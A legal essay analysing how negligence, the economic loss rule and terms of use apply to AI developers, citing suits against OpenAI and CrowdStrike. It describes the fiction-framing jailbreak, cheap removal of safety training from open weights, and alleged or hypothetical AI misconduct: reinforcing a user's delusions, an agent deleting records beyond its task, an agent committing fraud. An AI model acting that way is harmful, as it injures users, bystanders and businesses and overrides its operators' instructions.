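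*Merrill v. Navegar* (2001) offers little guidance on what ordinary negligence law requires of a company with no statute to protect it, although it looks even more useful to OpenAI because it is a California case. In 1993 Gian Luigi Ferri killed eight people in a San Francisco office tower, mostly with two semi-automatic pistols made by Navegar. Survivors and victims' relatives sued, arguing that the company should not have sold such weapons to the general public. The California Supreme Court ruled against them because a state statute then barred claims that a gun's dangers outweighed its benefits. The legislature repealed that statute in 2002.

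Since 2005, a federal statute has blocked most suits against gun makers over criminal misuse of their products. AI developers have no such statute, though one of the proposals discussed later would give them something similar. Developers can argue that the gun statute reflects a general view that makers should not be liable for what criminals do with their products, while claimants can reply that Congress would not have needed it if the common law already gave that protection.

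The gun statute has an exception for negligent entrustment, which means giving something to someone you know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a store sold a rifle to a man so drunk that the clerk had to fill in most of the purchase form. He shot his former girlfriend and left her paralysed. Florida's supreme court allowed her to recover damages from the store. She did not need to show a special relationship, because the careless act in negligent entrustment is handing over the item.

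Entrustment fits a developer's position better than the *Hamilton* line, because the company grants an account to a particular person and can take it back. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would argue that by June 2025 OpenAI knew what this person was likely to do with ChatGPT. But the traditional rule covers physical objects, and a court would have to extend it to a service. OpenAI also says it didn't know about the second account, so the plaintiffs would need to show that it had reason to know, for instance because simple checks would have linked that account to the first. Finally, the harm must come from the use of the thing entrusted. Van Rootselaar killed with guns, so the plaintiffs would need to show that ChatGPT's help contributed to the shooting in some identifiable way.

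The plaintiffs' claim for aiding and abetting is harder to prove than either form of negligence. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the US Supreme Court rejected Mexico's attempt to hold American gun makers liable for aiding unlawful sales by dealers. The Court held that a company does not take part in a crime just by knowing that some customers will break the law and doing too little about it. The decision interpreted federal law, but a judge could easily apply the same reasoning to a company that supplies a chatbot to millions of people. The plaintiffs would then have to show that OpenAI knowingly helped this particular shooter.

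### The Soelberg killings

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions that she was spying on him and had tried to poison him. First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court. In *Lyons*, the representative of Soelberg's estate sued in the federal court in San Francisco. Both suits rely on the same conversations, but OpenAI has different defences to each.

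Adams was a bystander who had accepted no terms of use, followed no advice and done nothing wrong, so comparative fault gives OpenAI no defense against her estate. OpenAI must argue that the crime of her son, Soelberg, was a superseding cause. Soelberg was a user who died by suicide, so *Lyons* raises the same questions as *Raine* about whether he chose his death freely and how much of the fault was his. A jury might also be reluctant to compensate the estate of a man who killed his mother. California bars negligence claims by people whose injuries resulted from their own felony, but only after a conviction, and Soelberg died before anyone could try him. Some other states have broader rules against profiting from one's own wrongdoing, so the choice between California and Connecticut law may matter a great deal.

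Soelberg's illness helps both estates. If delusions destroyed his ability to control himself, his suicide may fall within the exception in *Tate*, and his attack on his mother looks less like the free and malicious choice that broke the causal chain in *Watson*. OpenAI can argue against both estates that he was already ill and would have become violent anyway.

Unlike Ikner and Van Rootselaar, who allegedly got practical help with violence from ChatGPT, Soelberg allegedly got a reason to commit it. OpenAI cannot say that he would have found the same thing with a search engine, because no public website would have told him that his mother was plotting against him. His conversations also pointed to an identifiable victim, which would overcome the problem in *Thompson*. A failure-to-warn claim would still be weak unless someone at OpenAI had read the conversations, and the First County Bank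 suit is stronger as a complaint about what ChatGPT wrote.

In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit *Lyons* because federal courts stand aside for a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances. The state and federal courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same chats. Seeborg did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to Soelberg or to anyone else.

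### Jailbreaks, altered weights and public information

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. A developer whose model has been jailbroken can compare itself to a gun owner whose locked cabinet was forced open by a thief. If the lock was reasonable, the owner was not negligent, and a court need not ask whether the theft was a superseding cause. The comparison fails if the lock was known to be easy to open. Claiming that a request is for a story is one of the oldest jailbreaks, so a developer that left it working could not call its use extraordinary. The *Mother Jones* report suggests that ChatGPT recommended this trick to Van Rootselaar, which would weaken OpenAI's position further. If a jailbreak was new and took a skilled team weeks to discover, that would be good evidence that the developer had taken reasonable care.

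Most of the facts that help the plaintiffs against OpenAI are absent when a developer releases a model's weights for download. The developer cannot read anyone's conversations or close an account, and it has no investigators who could recognise a threat, so the duty to warn hardly arises. It also usually knows too little about any one downloader to be liable for negligent entrustment. Others may retrain the model to remove its refusals, and still others may package the result for the person who commits the crime. That chain is much closer to *Hamilton* than anything in the ChatGPT suits is.

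That leaves the decision to release the model. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) describes removing the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200 without damaging its general abilities. After such demonstrations, a developer can hardly call the removal of safeguards unforeseeable. Courts disagree about whether foreseeability is enough for liability. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory owner cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand was injured through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a substantial alteration that made a safe machine dangerous, even though it knew this customer was altering its machines. Courts in other states ask whether the alteration was foreseeable, which is much less favourable to a developer of open weights.

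The machine in *Robinson* was safe when it left the factory, and its gate was hard to remove by accident. A claimant could argue that a model with a dangerous ability and a $200 safeguard was never safe to publish. This argument would be weak for most models, since the benefits of open release are large and the extra danger may be small. It would be considerably stronger if the developer's own tests, run with the safeguards removed, had shown that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer could then have withheld that one model or removed the dangerous knowledge before release, and a jury could weigh the burden of doing so against a very large P × L.

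OpenAI replied to Joshi that the information was already public, which is an argument about factual cause. If Ikner would have learned how to load the gun from a manual and carried out the same attack, ChatGPT's answer made no difference. The argument is persuasive for the individual facts Joshi cites. For example, most students at Florida State could have guessed that the student union is busy at lunchtime. The argument is also relevant to breach, because a safeguard that hides freely available facts prevents little harm and annoys many innocent users.

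The argument is weaker where a chatbot adds something that public sources lack, by collecting scattered facts, correcting a user's mistakes or applying the answer to a particular plan. Jay Edelson, who represents the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, makes a version of this point in Claims Journal, contrasting ChatGPT with a Google search for where to buy a gun. Advice on improving a home-made ammunition device is a good example, because a manual isn't tailored to what the reader has built. To prove that ChatGPT caused a death, the plaintiffs would still need evidence that the device, or some other result of the advice, played a part in the attack.

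## Delta v. CrowdStrike and the economic loss rule: financial loss without injury

The suits over suicides and shootings concern deaths and bodily injuries, which negligence law covers most fully, but many failures of AI systems will cost people only money. An agent might place the wrong orders, delete a company's files or crash a payment network. Negligence law usually gives no compensation for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property. This is called the economic loss rule. For example, a cyclist who breaks a leg can recover a month's lost wages from the careless driver who hit her, but her employer cannot recover the profit it lost while she was away.

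The economic loss rule already protects most software companies. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, notes that courts have allowed suits over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a fuel-system chip that stalled a truck in an intersection. But he writes that software developers face "essentially no liability" for purely financial harm. Much software cannot physically hurt anyone, so the rule makes its developers nearly immune from negligence law.

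### Losses to strangers

One form of the rule protects defendants from claims by people they have no contract with. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, and the ship lost about two weeks while the dock replaced it. The companies that had chartered the ship sued for the loss of its use. Justice Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that they could not recover, because the damaged property belonged to the ship's owner and the dock had not known about the charter.

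*Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) applied similar reasoning to careless words. Accountants certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent, and gave the importer 32 copies to show to banks and other lenders. A lender relied on one and lost its money. Judge Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, rejected the lender's negligence claim because he feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He let the lender pursue a fraud claim.

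Cardozo worries that financial losses spread further than physical ones. A fire's physical damage stops at the last burned building, but the owners' customers, suppliers and employees lose money too, and so do the people who depend on them. Some of these losses are also other people's gains. If a café loses its lunch trade for a day, the café across the street may gain those customers, so the total harm to society is smaller than the sum of the claims.

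These reasons do not justify the rule in every case. Defendants already face enormous liability for physical harm, and the lender in *Ultramares* was a foreseeable victim with a definite loss. Arguments of this kind persuaded New Jersey's supreme court in *People Express v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), where a chemical leak at a railway yard forced an airline to leave its terminal at Newark airport for about 12 hours. The court let the airline sue for its lost business because the defendants could have foreseen harm to that particular class of victim. Few other states have gone this far.

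Cardozo's concern is especially relevant to general-purpose models. An audit covers one company, but thousands of businesses may depend on the same model, and a bad update could disrupt all of them at once. A court worried about unlimited liability will find that risk more alarming than an auditor's supplying 32 copies of a balance sheet.

### Losses between contracting parties

The rule's other form applies when the claimant and the defendant have a contract. The leading case is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), in which supertanker operators sued over defective turbines that had damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer has no duty in tort to prevent a product from injuring itself, and that buyers should rely on warranties and other contract terms.

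The rule is meant to hold parties to their bargain. A buyer who wants protection against breakdowns can negotiate a warranty, pay a higher price or buy insurance. If it accepts a cheaper deal with less protection, letting it recover in negligence would give it cover it didn't pay for. This argument is convincing for shipping companies but weaker for a shop that clicks "accept" on a developer's standard terms, which it cannot change. Musser reports that courts routinely enforce software vendors' disclaimers even in such contracts.

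### Ways around the rule

A claimant can avoid the stranger form of the rule by showing a special relationship with the defendant. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant in an airport building lost business because a contractor took too long to renovate the building. The restaurant had no contract with the contractor, but the California Supreme Court let it sue because the work was partly for its benefit and a delay would obviously hurt it. A developer that customises an agent to handle one hospital's billing might owe a similar duty to the doctors whose fees the agent collects, even if only the hospital signed the contract. The ordinary customers of a business that uses a standard model would have a much weaker case.

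Negligent misrepresentation is a second exception, and probably the most useful one for people who lose money by following a chatbot's advice. Nine years before *Ultramares*, Cardozo decided *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922). A seller of beans had hired professional weighers to certify the weight for a particular buyer. The certificate was wrong and the buyer overpaid. The court held the weighers liable to him because they knew exactly who would rely on their figures and for what transaction. The Second Restatement of Torts extends this duty to businesses that supply information to guide others in their transactions, but they owe it only to a limited group that they intend to reach or know their customer intends to reach.

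A chatbot user who asks for a tax deadline is closer to the bean buyer than to the lender in *Ultramares*, because the answer is addressed to that user, while a friend who receives a copy is closer to the lender. The user must still have reasonably relied on the answer, as with medical advice. The developer can also argue that it sells a general tool and is not in the business of supplying tax information.

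The third route is a duty independent of the contract. Everyone has a duty not to commit fraud, for example, even without a contract. Professionals such as lawyers and accountants also owe their clients a duty of care in tort, and can be liable for purely financial harm. Existing law generally does not class software developers as professionals in this sense. Musser argues that the law should treat them similarly, but limit the duty to customers with a contract or something close to one.

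### California and Florida

California applies both forms of the rule strictly. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a storage well near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months, and thousands of residents left the area. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected their claims for purely financial loss, although the harm was foreseeable and the businesses were nearby. The court found no principled way to separate these businesses from those a little further away, or from the suppliers of both. It distinguished *J'Aire* because the gas company had not been working for the businesses' benefit.

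The same court applied the contract form of the rule in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022). A homeowner who was behind on his loans alleged that he lost his house because the bank mishandled his requests to change the loan terms. The court held that the bank had no duty in negligence to process the requests carefully, because such a duty would alter the bank's rights under the loan contracts.

California does allow some claims of deliberate wrongdoing. In *Rattagan v. Uber* (2024), the California Supreme Court allowed claims for concealing facts, as well as for making false statements, in the performance of a contract. The claimant must be able to prove the fraud without relying on the contract's obligations, and the fraud must have exposed him to a risk that the parties did not reasonably contemplate when they made the contract. According to Holland & Knight (2024), lawyers had previously believed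 that the victim of such fraud had to show a false statement and a personal injury beyond lost money.

Florida took the opposite approach in *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013). After two hurricanes, a condominium association learned that its insurance would pay much less than its broker had led it to believe. The Florida Supreme Court held that the economic loss rule applies only to products liability and so did not block the association's claims against the broker. But Justice Pariente explained in a concurrence that a claimant still has to show a tort independent of the contract, so a customer cannot just relabel a broken promise as negligence.

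Under *Tiara*, a Florida business that has only lost money would do better to argue that an AI model is a service, because the economic loss rule then does not apply. Claimants usually argue the opposite, as Megan Garcia did when she wanted the court to treat Character.AI as a product so that she could use strict liability. A developer facing both kinds of claimant in Florida would contradict itself if it took the most convenient position against each.

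The economic loss rule varies by state. Musser reports that a federal judge hearing a nationwide suit over a data breach at the retailer Target compared the law of eleven states and found that in six of them the rule did not bar the claims on their face. Whether a financial claim survives can therefore depend on which state's law applies.

### Delta's claims against CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches its customers' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows machines. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. It took five days to recover, while American and United were almost back to normal within three. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against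 CrowdStrike*, CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's ageing systems and its refusal to accept help.

CrowdStrike's position resembles that of a company that supplies AI agents to businesses, though it is not being sued as an AI developer. Its software had deep access to customers' systems, it could change that software remotely, and one mistake reached everyone at once. In October 2024 Delta Air Lines (2024) sued in a Georgia state court on nine counts, including breach of contract, gross negligence, fraud, computer trespass and strict liability for a defective product. It put its direct losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that Georgia's economic loss rule "specifically precludes" recovering such losses in tort, according to NBC Philadelphia. The companies' 2022 contract capped damages, so Delta had a strong reason to look for claims outside the contract.

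Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on CrowdStrike's motion to dismiss on 16 May 2025. She accepted that the economic loss rule applied to the companies' relationship and found Delta's general arguments against it unpersuasive. She wrote that both were "successful, sophisticated business entities" and could have written their contract to avoid the rule. But she let several tort claims continue.

Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) says that Delta can pursue much of its case, which seems more accurate than Transportation Today's description of a judge dismantling most of it. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* explains that Delta had already withdrawn its claims for product liability and unfair business practices, so the judge did not reject them.

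The computer trespass claim is the easiest to reconcile with the economic loss rule. Delta alleges that it had opted out of automatic updates and that CrowdStrike knowingly installed this one anyway. Georgia's statute forbids certain unauthorised uses of a computer and lets the victim recover damages, expressly including lost profits. The statute imposes this duty on strangers as well as suppliers. A court would have little reason to use a judge-made rule to block compensation for financial loss when the legislature has authorised it.

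Part of the fraud claim also survived. Ellerbe dismissed the allegations about statements CrowdStrike made before the contract took effect on 30 June 2022, but according to the encyclopaedia article *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*, Delta may still try to prove that CrowdStrike falsely promised not to install an unauthorised "back door" in Delta's systems.

It is harder to explain why the gross negligence claim survived. In Georgia, gross negligence means failing to take even slight care. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike barely tested the update and released it to everyone at once instead of in stages, and that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. Ellerbe also cited a public statement by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". These allegations strongly suggest carelessness, but the economic loss rule can block a claim however careless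 the defendant was. The claim most likely survived because Delta had plausibly alleged a duty independent of the contract. That is debatable, because a duty to test updates is hard to separate from the agreement under which CrowdStrike supplied them.

The stage of the case may explain part of the result. Transportation Today notes that a Georgia judge cannot dismiss a claim unless it is certain to fail, a standard even more favourable to claimants than the federal one. Ellerbe could still reject the gross negligence claim after seeing the evidence. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, told Jones that he expects the company to pay no more than "single-digit millions", and Delta said it remained confident. According to SecurityWeek, the dispute was still unresolved in January 2026, when a different judge dismissed a suit by CrowdStrike's shareholders.

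Courts elsewhere have been less receptive to similar claims. White and Williams' *Economic Loss Doctrine Limits Recovery in Illinois Cyberattack Litigation* describes a suit against CDK, which supplies software to car dealers, by a customer that lost profits when a cyberattack made the software unavailable. The court dismissed the customer's tort claims, declining to hold CDK to a professional duty of care like an accountant's, but allowed the contract claim to continue.

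Colorado would be a particularly bad place to repeat Delta's argument. Its supreme court refused to make an exception to the rule for "willful and wanton" conduct in a case where an insurer blamed a building contractor for a restaurant fire, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado Supreme Court Rules There Is No Exception to the Economic Loss*. If deliberate recklessness creates no exception, gross negligence cannot either. Clark Hill's *Colorado Supreme Court Holds the Economic Loss Rule Does Not Bar Fraudulent* explains that Colorado does let a party sue if the other side used fraud to get it to sign a contract.

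An AI developer that replaced the model behind its customers' agents overnight, without a staged release, would face much the same gross negligence allegations as CrowdStrike. The trespass claim would be less of a threat, because customers normally give an agent permission to use their systems and would have to show that it exceeded that permission. They would also have to connect the agent's conduct to something the developer knew. CrowdStrike sent out the update itself, whereas a developer may learn what an agent did only when the customer complains.

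Delta's passengers also lost money in the outage and had no contract with CrowdStrike. In June 2025, a federal judge in Texas dismissed a class action by air travellers. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* reports that he found their claims barred by the federal Airline Deregulation Act, which limits state regulation of airlines. He did not dismiss them under *Robins Dry Dock*, though it was an obvious obstacle. Because the decision rests on an airline statute, it is of little use to an AI developer whose customers are in other industries.

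### Two financial claims against OpenAI

Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and other authors sued OpenAI for training its models on their books. Most of their claims concerned copyright, but they also alleged that OpenAI had been negligent in collecting and controlling their work. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2024), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the negligence claim because the plaintiffs had not identified a duty. They cited no law requiring OpenAI to safeguard the public information in their books, and possessing the books did not create a special relationship. Their only precedent involved a company that held people's confidential personal data.

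OpenAI had not raised the economic loss rule. The judge wrote in a footnote that the rule "may also preclude recovery", and cited California cases that limit negligence to physical injury and property damage. The footnote is a hint about how she might have ruled, not part of her decision. She also let the authors amend the claim.

The American subsidiary of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. It alleges that ChatGPT helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had settled, and that the insurer then had to spend heavily on lawyers to answer her filings. The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence, but it does not plead negligence.

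Suing for interference with a contract makes sense because Nippon Life is a stranger to OpenAI and its legal fees are a pure economic loss. The economic loss rule does not apply to interference, which is an intentional tort. But the insurer will have to show that OpenAI knew of the settlement and either meant to disrupt it or knew that disruption was almost certain. If the user described the settlement to the model in a chat but no one at OpenAI knew of it, the company's position is similar to that of the dry dock that had never heard of the charter.

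Neither suit is a good test of the economic loss rule, since OpenAI did not invoke it in *Tremblay* and Nippon Life did not plead negligence. Rulings on ordinary software are a better guide to how the rule would apply to AI developers.

### An agent that deletes a shop's records

Suppose a bicycle shop subscribes to an AI agent and asks it to remove duplicate entries from its records. The agent deletes all the records and the backup. The shop spends $20,000 reconstructing them and loses $60,000 in profit while it does so. A parts supplier that depends on the shop's orders loses $15,000. One of the deleted records was a note that a customer's brakes were cracked. The shop returns her bicycle unrepaired, the brakes fail, and she breaks her leg. She has $30,000 in medical bills and loses $10,000 in wages. All three sue the developer, alleging that it carelessly failed to test the agent for destructive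 mistakes.

The economic loss rule does not bar the customer's claim, because her financial loss of $10,000 in wages resulted from her broken leg. She still has to prove breach and causation, and the developer will argue that a competent mechanic would have checked the brakes before returning the bicycle.

The supplier will almost certainly lose. It has no contract with the developer, and none of its property was damaged. Even New Jersey's more generous approach would probably not help, because the developer had no more reason to foresee harm to this supplier than to the many other businesses that deal with the developer's customers.

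The shop's claim depends on whether deleting data counts as damaging property. If it does, the shop has a claim for the $20,000 and perhaps also for the $60,000 that followed from the damage. If it doesn't, the whole $80,000 is a pure economic loss, and in most states the shop can sue only under its contract, subject to any limit on damages in it.

Musser treats deleted information as a purely economic injury, and some case law supports that view. In *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995), a federal appeals court barred a pharmacy's negligence claim over a computer system that had lost the pharmacy's data. Insurance cases are divided. In 2000, a federal court in Arizona held that a policy covering "physical damage" applied when a power cut wiped programming from a company's computers. In 2003, another federal appeals court held that customers' data and software were not "tangible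 property" under America Online's liability policy.

The shop has a good argument that damage to its electronic ledger is property damage. If the developer's employee had carelessly burned a paper ledger, he would clearly have damaged property, and the information in an electronic ledger is just as useful. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court accepted a similar comparison when it held that a person can sue over the wrongful taking of electronic records. *East River* does not bar this claim, because the shop created the records itself and they were never part of the product it bought. In a later case, the US Supreme Court treated equipment added by a ship's first owner as property separate from the ship.

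But *Thyroff* concerned the deliberate taking of records. Extending it to negligence could remove much of the protection that software companies now have, because almost any serious computer failure destroys some data. A court might compromise by compensating the shop for the cost of reconstructing its records but not for its lost profits. Until more courts decide the point, the shop should expect to lose in negligence. The European Union's new product liability directive would not help the shop either, because it counts the destruction of data as damage but excludes data used for professional purposes.

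### Purely emotional harm

Negligence law limits claims for emotional harm in a similar way. Someone who suffers distress because of a physical injury can recover for both. Without a physical injury, the claim usually has to fit one of a few narrow categories. A person whom the defendant put in immediate physical danger can often sue for the fright. In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), the California Supreme Court let a mother sue after she saw a careless driver kill her daughter. Some relationships also create a duty, such as the one between an undertaker and a dead person's family.

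A company's relationship with its customer is seldom enough to create a duty to protect the customer from emotional distress. Ramakrishnan cites a 2011 New Jersey case in which a restaurant served meat to a group of vegetarians whose beliefs forbade eating it. The court held that the restaurant had no duty to protect them from the resulting distress, and it also rejected their product liability claim.

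These limits matter to the users in the coordinated ChatGPT suits who survived and are suing over psychological injuries. California law is relatively favorable to them. In *Molien v. Kaiser* (1980), a doctor wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis and advised her to have her husband tested. The marriage broke down, and the California Supreme Court let the husband sue even though he had no physical injury. Later decisions require a duty that the defendant assumed, that the law imposes or that arises from the parties' relationship. A user who received months of personal advice from a chatbot can argue that the relationship created such a duty, but a court might treat it as an ordinary sale of a service.

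Florida is stricter. In *R.J. v. Humana* (1995), a man lived for about 19 months with a mistaken HIV diagnosis. The Florida Supreme Court held that he could not recover for his distress without a physical impact or injury, though it allowed him to allege harm from unnecessary treatment. If a chatbot gave a Floridian the same false diagnosis, he would probably face the same obstacle unless he took medicine that made him ill.

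There is a reasonable case for keeping some limit. Ramakrishnan points out that a general duty to avoid causing severe distress could make developers liable for retiring a model that people had become attached to. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, some users compared the loss to a death.

### Fraud and abuse by a model

Ramakrishnan uses the term "remedial black hole" for cases in which a developer's carelessness leads to a serious wrong but negligence law gives the victim no claim. In one of his examples, a developer carelessly fails to test an AI agent for fraudulent behaviour. A user then tells the agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds an innocent person.

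If a human employee had committed the fraud in the course of the job, the victim could generally sue both the employee and the employer. The AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued. The developer did not intend to deceive anyone, so it has not committed fraud itself. The victim's loss is purely financial, so the economic loss rule blocks a negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a stock trader who carelessly lets his parrot escape. The trader would owe nothing to someone who lost money by following what the bird said about the market. The usual rule treats the fraudulent agent and the parrot alike, though most people would see a great difference between them.

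The victim might instead recover from the business that used the agent, especially if it kept the money, and a victim who dealt directly with the developer's own chatbot could try a claim for negligent misrepresentation. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let a charity sue a bank for negligently supervising an investment banker who had tricked the charity into a fake investment. The charity was not the bank's customer, but the court allowed the claim because the charity had alleged that the bank should have known of his dangerous behaviour. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely economic. *Moore* would help a victim if the developer had seen the model deceive people in tests, but a court would first have to accept that training a model is comparable to supervising an employee.

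His second example is a model that has sexualised conversations with a child and causes severe emotional distress. The child was never in physical danger, did not watch a relative die and has no relationship with the developer that courts have traditionally recognised. Sewell Setzer's mother avoided this problem because her claims concerned his death. A child who survived similar conversations without physical harm could have a weaker legal claim, even if the company's conduct was the same.

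Ramakrishnan may be too pessimistic about the child's case. The Third Restatement recognises a duty in activities and relationships where carelessness is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. An app that offers teenagers romantic conversations with artificial characters seems to fit that description well. Courts have applied the principle mostly to older situations, such as the mishandling of bodies, so a claimant would still be asking the court to extend it. The fraud victim's case is harder because the rule against recovering pure economic loss is firmer.

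The same gap appears when an agent wrongly detains someone or enters a computer system without permission. Suppose a shop uses an agent to stop suspected thieves, and the agent locks an innocent customer inside. False imprisonment is generally an intentional tort, so the customer has no ordinary negligence claim against a developer that failed to test the agent. An agent might also repeatedly enter a company's database without damaging it, forcing the company to pay for an investigation and better security. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should close these gaps with a new duty of care, which a later section considers.

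## Walters v. OpenAI and the terms of use: disclaimers, damage caps and arbitration

The economic loss rule leaves most business customers with only their contract, and the developer usually wrote it. Consumers accept similar terms when they open an account. People often call all of this fine print a disclaimer, but it contains four different devices:

- Warnings tell users that the model's output may be wrong.
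- Under an exculpatory clause, a user gives up the right to sue or accepts a cap on damages.
- An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker, usually with a ban on class actions.
- An indemnity requires a business customer to repay the developer for claims that other people bring.

### What users agree to

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026 and cover individual users outside Europe, users agree that "Output may not always be accurate", that it is no substitute for professional advice, and that they use it "at your sole risk". The terms exclude lost profits and lost data, and cap OpenAI's total liability at $100 or the user's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who has only used the free version can therefore recover at most $100, and someone who has paid $20 a month for a year can recover at most $240.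 Disputes go to arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. Only businesses and organisations have to indemnify OpenAI.

Other developers have used the same kind of cap. Google's general terms of May 2024 set the cap at no less than $200, and Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms set it at six months of payments or $100, whichever was greater. Neither company required consumers to arbitrate, so their users could dispute the cap in court. OpenAI's business terms, which cover companies that build on its models, also limit damages to 12 months' payments.

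### Walters and the effect of a warning

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, it produced a summary saying that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that the accusation was fabricated. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia for defamation, the tort of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement.

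According to Walters's brief in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), a federal judge and then a state judge refused to dismiss the suit. But on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, as Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports. She gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own: the text did not defame Walters, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no damages to recover.

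The warnings mattered to whether the text was defamatory, because defamation depends on how a reasonable reader would understand the words. They could not count as a promise by Walters to accept the risk of errors, since he was not the person using ChatGPT. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's finding that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses". Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Cason concluded that a reasonable user in his position would not have taken the text as fact without checking it.

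Goldman remarks that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, this whole type of litigation is moot. The ruling is narrower, because Cason relied on Riehl's scepticism as well as the warnings. Testimony from an employer who asked a chatbot about a job applicant, believed a false answer and rejected her would be much more damaging to the developer. Tedone doubts that courts will continue to give disclaimers this much weight as people come to trust AI more and use it in professional decisions.

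### What the court said about negligence

A private person suing for defamation must usually prove at least negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent facts. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, since a developer would have to pay for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took". Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he had not rebutted OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to avoid such errors "industry-leading".

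This is consistent with *Garcia*, in which Judge Conway held that releasing Character.AI to the public had created a foreseeable risk. Conway was deciding whether the company owed a duty, while Cason was deciding whether OpenAI had breached one. Together, the rulings suggest that a claimant can use the release to establish a duty but must then identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. Walters identified no such precaution, whereas the Raines allege that OpenAI removed its rule against discussing self-harm.

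Goldman worries that a company as large as OpenAI effectively sets the industry's standard and will therefore always meet it. That is a real risk in defamation cases like this one, where the standard of care under Cason is the skill of the defendant's profession. The risk is smaller in ordinary injury cases, because a jury can find that a whole industry has been careless.

Walters also had two problems that most injured users won't have, and they made his claim unusually weak. He was a public figure with a large radio audience, so he also had to prove "actual malice". Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that this required clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that they were likely to be. He also admitted in his deposition that he had suffered no actual damages. The decision is a ruling by one trial judge.

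### Warnings when a user is hurt

A user who is injured by following ChatGPT's medical advice believed it, unlike Riehl. A warning can still help the developer show that it took care and that the user was at fault. How much it helps depends on where it appears and how specific it is. A line under an answer about drug doses, telling the user to call a pharmacist before taking a second pill, deserves far more weight than a general sentence in terms of use that few people open.

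A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The correct rule was elsewhere on the website, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the site against another.

A warning is also a weak defense to a design claim. Under the Third Restatement, a manufacturer that can reasonably remove a danger should do so and cannot just warn about it. For example, a developer that could have stopped its model from setting doses for children gains little by telling parents that the model makes mistakes.

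OpenAI relied on its terms of use when it answered the Raine family's complaint. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI supported its misuse defence by citing the requirement to follow its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that OpenAI also cited the limitation of liability and the language about using the service at one's "sole risk".

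The broken rules are at most evidence of Adam's fault, because a company cannot end its duty of care by forbidding people to be in danger. Claimants can also use the policies against OpenAI. One woman says that a ChatGPT user harassed her. According to her complaint, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), she told OpenAI that he was breaking its usage policies, named him, and described the clinical-style reports he was sending to her family and colleagues. She claims that OpenAI was careless in failing to enforce its own rules.

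### Caps and releases that courts refuse to enforce

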